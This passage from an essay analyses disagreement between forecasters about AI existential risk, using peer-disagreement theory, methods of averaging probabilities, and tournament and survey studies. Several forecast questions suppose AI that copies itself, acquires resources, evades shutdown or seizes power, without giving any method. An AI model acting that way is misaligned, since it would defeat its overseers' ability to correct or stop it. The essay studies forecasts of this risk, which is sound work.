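Permissivism allows two people to disagree without either having made a mistake, unlike in a dispute over a restaurant bill, which has one right answer. Jackson and LaFore point out that if evidence can be permissive, Ada may not have to revise her credence even if many equally able people disagree with her. Ben's 1% might come from standards that differ from hers but are also rational. Walker, in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, doubts that permissivism can excuse all sides in many philosophical disputes.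 Ada must also judge whether the evidence about AI is permissive enough to allow both forecasts, and Ben might disagree with her about that too.

The equal-weight view also seems to undermine itself. Suppose Elga is 90% confident in the view and meets Kelly, who is equally able and gives it 10%. Under it, Elga should lower his confidence to about 50%, and he would then have much less reason to follow it. Elga answered that a basic rule for forming beliefs has to make an exception for itself. He compared such a rule to a consumer magazine that also rates consumer magazines. If the magazine recommended a rival that gave different advice on toasters, readers could not follow all of the first magazine's advice. Critics find the exception too convenient. Christensen accepts that the equal-weight view can require its holders to doubt it, but points out that this doesn't show it to be false.

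### Two ways to split the difference

Even if Ada and Ben agree to give their forecasts equal weight, they still have to choose whether to average their probabilities or their log-odds. The average of 20% and 1% is 10.5%. The average of their log-odds, −2.0 and −6.6 bits, is −4.3 bits, which is a probability of 4.8%. If a safety measure is justified only when the chance of catastrophe is above 7%, they would support it using the first average but not the second.

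The table compares the two methods, using the warning sign with a likelihood ratio of 8 as new evidence.

| | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada at 20%, Ben at 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| They average, then see the warning sign | 48% | 29% |
| They see the warning sign, then average | 37% | 29% |
| Ada at 20%, Ben at 0.01% | 10.0% | 0.5% |

Averaging log-odds gives the same result whether Ada and Ben average before or after seeing the evidence, but averaging probabilities does so only if they also change the weights. Ada gave the sign a 12% chance of appearing and Ben gave it 5.35%, so when it appears, Ada's forecast should get about 69% of the weight. With that weight, averaging probabilities after the sign also gives 48%.

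Averaging log-odds has its own fault, since the result can change when a catastrophe is split into kinds. Suppose there are two kinds that cannot both happen. Ada gives them 19% and 1%, and Ben gives each 0.5%. Averaging the log-odds for each kind and adding the resulting probabilities gives 4.0%, while averaging the log-odds of their totals, 20% and 1%, gives 4.8%. Averaging probabilities gives 10.5% either way. The methods also differ in the last row of the table, where Ben's move from 1% to 0.01% barely changes the average of probabilities but cuts the probability obtained by averaging log-odds to about a tenth.

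The better method depends on why they are averaging. If Ada thinks her assessment and Ben's are equally likely to be correct, her credence should be the average of 20% and 1%, or 10.5%. If they want a compromise between their priors that treats later evidence consistently without changing the weights, averaging the log-odds makes more sense. Neither method is right if they each have evidence they have not yet shared, because the combined evidence could support a credence above 20% or below 1%.

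### Who counts as a peer

The equal-weight view applies to people who are equally likely to be right about the question in dispute, whom philosophers call epistemic peers. Suppose Ada has spent ten years building AI systems but nobody has ever scored her forecasts, while Ben has an excellent record of forecasting elections and wars but knows little about AI. Are they peers? Her knowledge may help her to judge what an AI system will do, and his record suggests that he is good at turning evidence into probabilities. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes that would show which skill matters more. (Studies have compared AI experts with people who have strong forecasting records, but mostly on questions that will not be settled for years.)

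Elga noticed that people with deep disagreements may not regard each other as peers. His example is two people who disagree about abortion and also about many related moral questions. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of the related questions, so neither expects the other to be right about abortion. Ada and Ben may similarly disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether its goals will match its makers' and how governments will respond. If Ada may count Ben's views on these questions as mistakes, the equal weight view doesn't require her to change her credence much. But if Independence excludes those views because they are part of the same dispute, she may have too little other evidence to judge his reliability.

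Dividing the question into steps can help. Suppose Ada and Ben agree that a catastrophe would require developers to build a system that tries to seize power and institutions to fail to stop it. Ada gives the first step a 40% chance and the second, if the first happens, a 50% chance, which makes 20% overall. Ben gives each step 10%, which makes 1%. If they agree that Ada knows more about AI systems and Ben knows more about institutions, they can combine her 40% with his 10% to get 4%, which is lower than both the arithmetic mean (10.5%) and the geometric mean (about 4.5%) of their overall estimates. They may still disagree about who is the better judge of each step. But using Ben's estimate for the first step and Ada's for the second would give 5%, so in this example that disagreement matters much less than their original one.

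## What studies of AI-risk forecasters show about their disagreement

We can decide why Ada and Ben disagree because we invented them, but researchers have to infer why real forecasters disagree from the arguments they give and from what changes their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants forecast risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts on these risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or two. They worked partly in teams, and prizes for good written arguments gave them a reason to try to persuade each other.

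Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians. The last column shows the gap between the two groups in bits.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 7.6 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 5.2 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 5.1 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 2.8 |
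| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 2.6 |

Extinction here includes a fall in population below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years. With later deadlines, the gap between superforecasters and experts grows in percentage points, but it shrinks in bits because the superforecasters' odds rise by a larger factor. So part of the disagreement seems to be about when AI might become dangerous. The figures for 2030 are the least reliable, since few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand, and confusing the two changes the log-odds by 3.3 bits.

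After the tournament, the Institute asked what people would forecast if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap fell only from 3.2 bits to 2.7, so the arrival date of such systems explains little of it. When the deadline was 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%, which are 1.3 bits apart. (The wording of these later questions did not require AI to be the cause of extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

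### An eight-week argument

Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the follow-up study that the Institute ran in April and May 2023 to test this objection, in which the two groups ended at 20% and 0.12%.

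The researchers chose eleven sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters. They also chose eleven "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and each tried to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

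The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These changes reduced the 8.4-bit gap between the groups by 0.7 bits.

Forecasts also varied widely within each group. By the end, the sceptics' forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a spread of more than 14 bits, which is almost twice the 7.7-bit gap between the two groups' medians. The concerned group's forecasts ranged from 2.4% to 55%, so the most worried sceptic and the least worried concerned participant nearly agreed. Because the researchers chose participants because they disagreed, the gap between the medians partly reflects whom they invited and is not an estimate of how divided forecasters are in general.

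Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, they might expect different things by 2030, they might expect different things in the longer run, or they might have different outlooks on the world that go beyond AI.

### How much was missing information?

If the groups had disagreed because they did not know each other's arguments, eight weeks should have brought them closer. At the end, each side listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. The sceptics said that extinction would take many separate failures, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger rests on theory. The concerned group gave nearly the same list when asked for the sceptics' best points. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this moderate evidence that the groups had engaged with each other's arguments.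 They add that some participants still felt misunderstood, and that summarising an argument may require less understanding than judging it.

The reasons participants gave for changing their forecasts also suggest that the debate supplied little new information. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited the response of governments and the public to GPT-4, which came out just before the study, and anyone could have learned of that response from the news. Only one cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding a sixth increase that only corrected a typing error.

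Small shifts in belief are common when opponents work together. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

People new to the subject behave differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

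| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Before the event, people who knew more did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than people who knew less, so the newcomers were not just moving toward the estimates of better-informed people. The pattern fits the idea that arguments change people's views mainly when they first hear them. If so, neither the tournament nor the eight-week study should have changed the views of people who already knew the arguments well.

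Other explanations remain. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The two authors were the speaker and the moderator. The question also asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

The audience may have updated rationally, even though someone who updates by conditionalization cannot expect a talk to raise her credence on average. All 89 people heard the same talk, so if its arguments were better than they had expected, most of them could reasonably have changed their credence in the same direction.

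### Which catastrophe, and by when

The Institute gave both groups the same definition, so different definitions cannot directly explain the gap of 7.7 bits. But the groups' forecasts were much closer on some of the other events it asked about.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 7.7 |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 5.5 |
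| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 0.6 |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% | 0.3 |

The first two questions have the same deadline, so the drop from 7.7 to 5.5 bits comes from the difference in severity between their outcomes. Many sceptics thought AI might kill a great many people but doubted that it could reach everyone in remote places. The third question covers extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being, and has a much later deadline.

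Other answers suggest that the deadline matters a lot. When asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave a median of 2450. The concerned group put most of its probability of bad outcomes before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the main causes of the disagreement is that the groups differ on how soon they expect AI to far surpass humans.

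In public arguments about AI risk, people rarely say what period their forecasts cover. A sceptic who says there is a 30% chance that AI will end badly and a concerned forecaster who says 40% may therefore seem to agree, even though they would give very different probabilities for this century.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Both groups expect AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, yet the median sceptic expects humans to stay in charge for another 350 years. Some sceptics explained the gap by saying that such a system would also need strong physical abilities, or that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The Forecasting Research Institute lists the reason for the gap as a question for further research.

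### Ten minutes or an hour

Some of the forecasts were not yet stable. The researchers asked twice whether testers would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The main difference was that participants spent about ten minutes on the first version and an hour on the second, though the wording also changed slightly.

The concerned group's median probability for this finding fell by one bit between the two forecasts, from 40% to 25%. The sceptics' median stayed at 1%, but their forecast of existential catastrophe if the finding did occur rose by two bits, from 0.25% to 1%. The groups were small, so one or two people changing their answers could explain some of the movement. Even so, the movement was larger than that on the main question over the whole eight weeks.

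This looks like unfinished reasoning, which nobody forecasting dozens of events could avoid. It probably does not explain most of the gap, because random errors would push people in both directions and would not keep the odds implied by one group's median about 200 times as high as the other's. An error shared by a whole group could produce such a gap, and more time or a larger group might not expose it.

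### What they argue about, and what would change their minds

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of the disagreement in what people say in public. They used several language models to extract arguments about AI from the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, many with scientists and technologists. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a current fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. The study then compared over 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and identified premises that could not both be true.

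Root disagreements are those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. Causal claims and forecasts were more common among root disagreements than among premises. Causal claims made up 40.1% of root disagreements and 28.6% of premises, while forecasts made up 25.7% and 10.7%. Claims about current facts were less common among root disagreements (19.0%) than among premises (38.6%), as were claims about values (11.1% and 16.6%). For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

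The low share for current facts agrees with the Institute's finding that missing information was not the main problem. But the guests on one podcast are an unusual sample, and they gave arguments rather than probabilities. The models also had to supply premises that speakers left unstated, including about a third of the causal claims. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

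Koçak and colleagues suggest that research can narrow causal disagreements and that time will narrow disagreements over forecasts. The Institute's participants looked for questions whose answers might narrow their disagreements by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 possible "cruxes" and made forecasts on the best of them. The researchers asked for each person's forecast of catastrophe if the event in a crux happened, and calculated the forecast if it did not. The table gives the medians for four events.

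| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned, sceptics) | Concerned group's forecast if it happens, if not | Sceptics' forecast if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
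| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |

The first event was among the best cruxes for bringing the groups together. The typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart. The researchers calculated that learning whether it happened would leave them 21.5 points apart on average, closing about 5% of the gap.

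The groups also disagree about what the finding would mean. It would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, a change of 3.3 bits, because the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, but it would leave the concerned group's median at 25%. If the testers reported such abilities, the gap between the groups would shrink from 8.4 bits to about 5.

The sceptics could not have expected any question to change their forecasts much more. A forecaster's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences she might hold later, so a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that would raise her to 1%. Resolving a crux can close much of the gap only if the answer surprises a sceptic.

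Someone in neither group could learn more. The concerned group gave the testers' finding 25 times the probability that the sceptics did, so if it occurs, it will favour the concerned group's view of AI by 4.6 bits. If it does not occur, that will favour the sceptics' view by only 0.4 bits, because the concerned group also thought it probably would not occur. An outsider would still have to judge whether the group with the better view of AI in 2030 also has the better view of 2100.

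Of the questions that will have answers by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The sceptics would not change their own estimates at all if the safety researchers halved theirs. The concerned group would change its estimates if the superforecasters became more worried, but by less than if the safety researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treat such changes as a sign of new evidence, though deference to friends and colleagues could produce the same answers. Either way, each side treats its own members as better judges of AI risk, which helps to explain why neither moved as far towards the other as people who regard each other as peers might have.

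### Does a good record go with high or low estimates?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome in four cases.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
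|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematical problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Their product is about 65, or 6 bits, but multiplying them is valid only if the four results are independent. All four reflect the same unexpectedly fast progress, so together they may provide little more evidence than the one or two bits that each provides alone.

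AI's performance on benchmarks is evidence about how fast AI improves, which is only one part of a forecast of extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose to only 1%. A superforecaster could therefore accept that she was wrong about the benchmarks and still give extinction a much lower probability than the experts do.

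On climate technology, both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The Institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In 2022, the people who best predicted other participants' forecasts had tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. Hadshar thought this might be a reason to trust the lower estimates more, if people with that skill are also better at predicting events. She also warned that the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to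 each other. The later results do not support favouring either low or high estimates, but the test was weak, because it measured accuracy on only 38 questions, most of them not about AI.

A simple rule that predicts no change did as well as individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The sceptics in the 2023 study also relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption did well across the tournament as a whole but badly on the AI benchmarks, so the sceptics can cite the overall result and the concerned group can cite the benchmarks. These results do not show whether a catastrophe in 2080 is more like the typical tournament question or the questions about AI benchmarks.

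### Looking for the priors

Much of the remaining disagreement looks like a difference in starting points. The two groups made different assumptions about the pace of change. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference may not reflect a general preference for theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who expects no break can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

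The two sides also divided the problem differently. Several sceptics argued that extinction needs many things to go wrong, while one concerned participant argued that survival needs many things to go right. Suppose each side lists five independent steps and gives every step a 50% chance. The sceptic then gets a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned participant gets 97%. They are almost 10 bits apart, although neither is more confident than the other about any single step. As with the cube factory, the result depends on how the problem is described. But nobody can coherently accept both sets of probabilities, so anyone who compared the lists would have to change some of the 50% figures. A commenter noticed that the sceptics had left the argument about survival out of their summary of the other side's case, so they may not have made this comparison.

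These studies recorded people's present forecasts and how they expected to react to future events, but none measured a prior directly. People with quite different priors could give the same answers. To estimate Ada's prior, a researcher would have to ask how many bits she assigns to each piece of evidence she has used, then subtract the total from her present log-odds. If her log-odds are now −2 bits, and she assigns 3 bits to laboratory findings and 1 to recent progress, her prior was −6 bits, or about 1.5%. But Ada might be unable to separate her prior from the evidence, since she has been learning about the world all her life.

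Something other than evidence may contribute to the disagreement. The Institute noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, which may mean they were more conscientious. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group might be more open to new experience. These are only guesses, because the study had just 22 people and recruited the two groups differently. If larger studies found that personality predicts forecasts of AI catastrophe among people with the same information, Hanson's question about the origin of priors would apply to both sides. Sceptics would need a reason to think that conscientious people are born with better priors about AI, and concerned forecasters would need a reason to think the same of people who are open to new experience.
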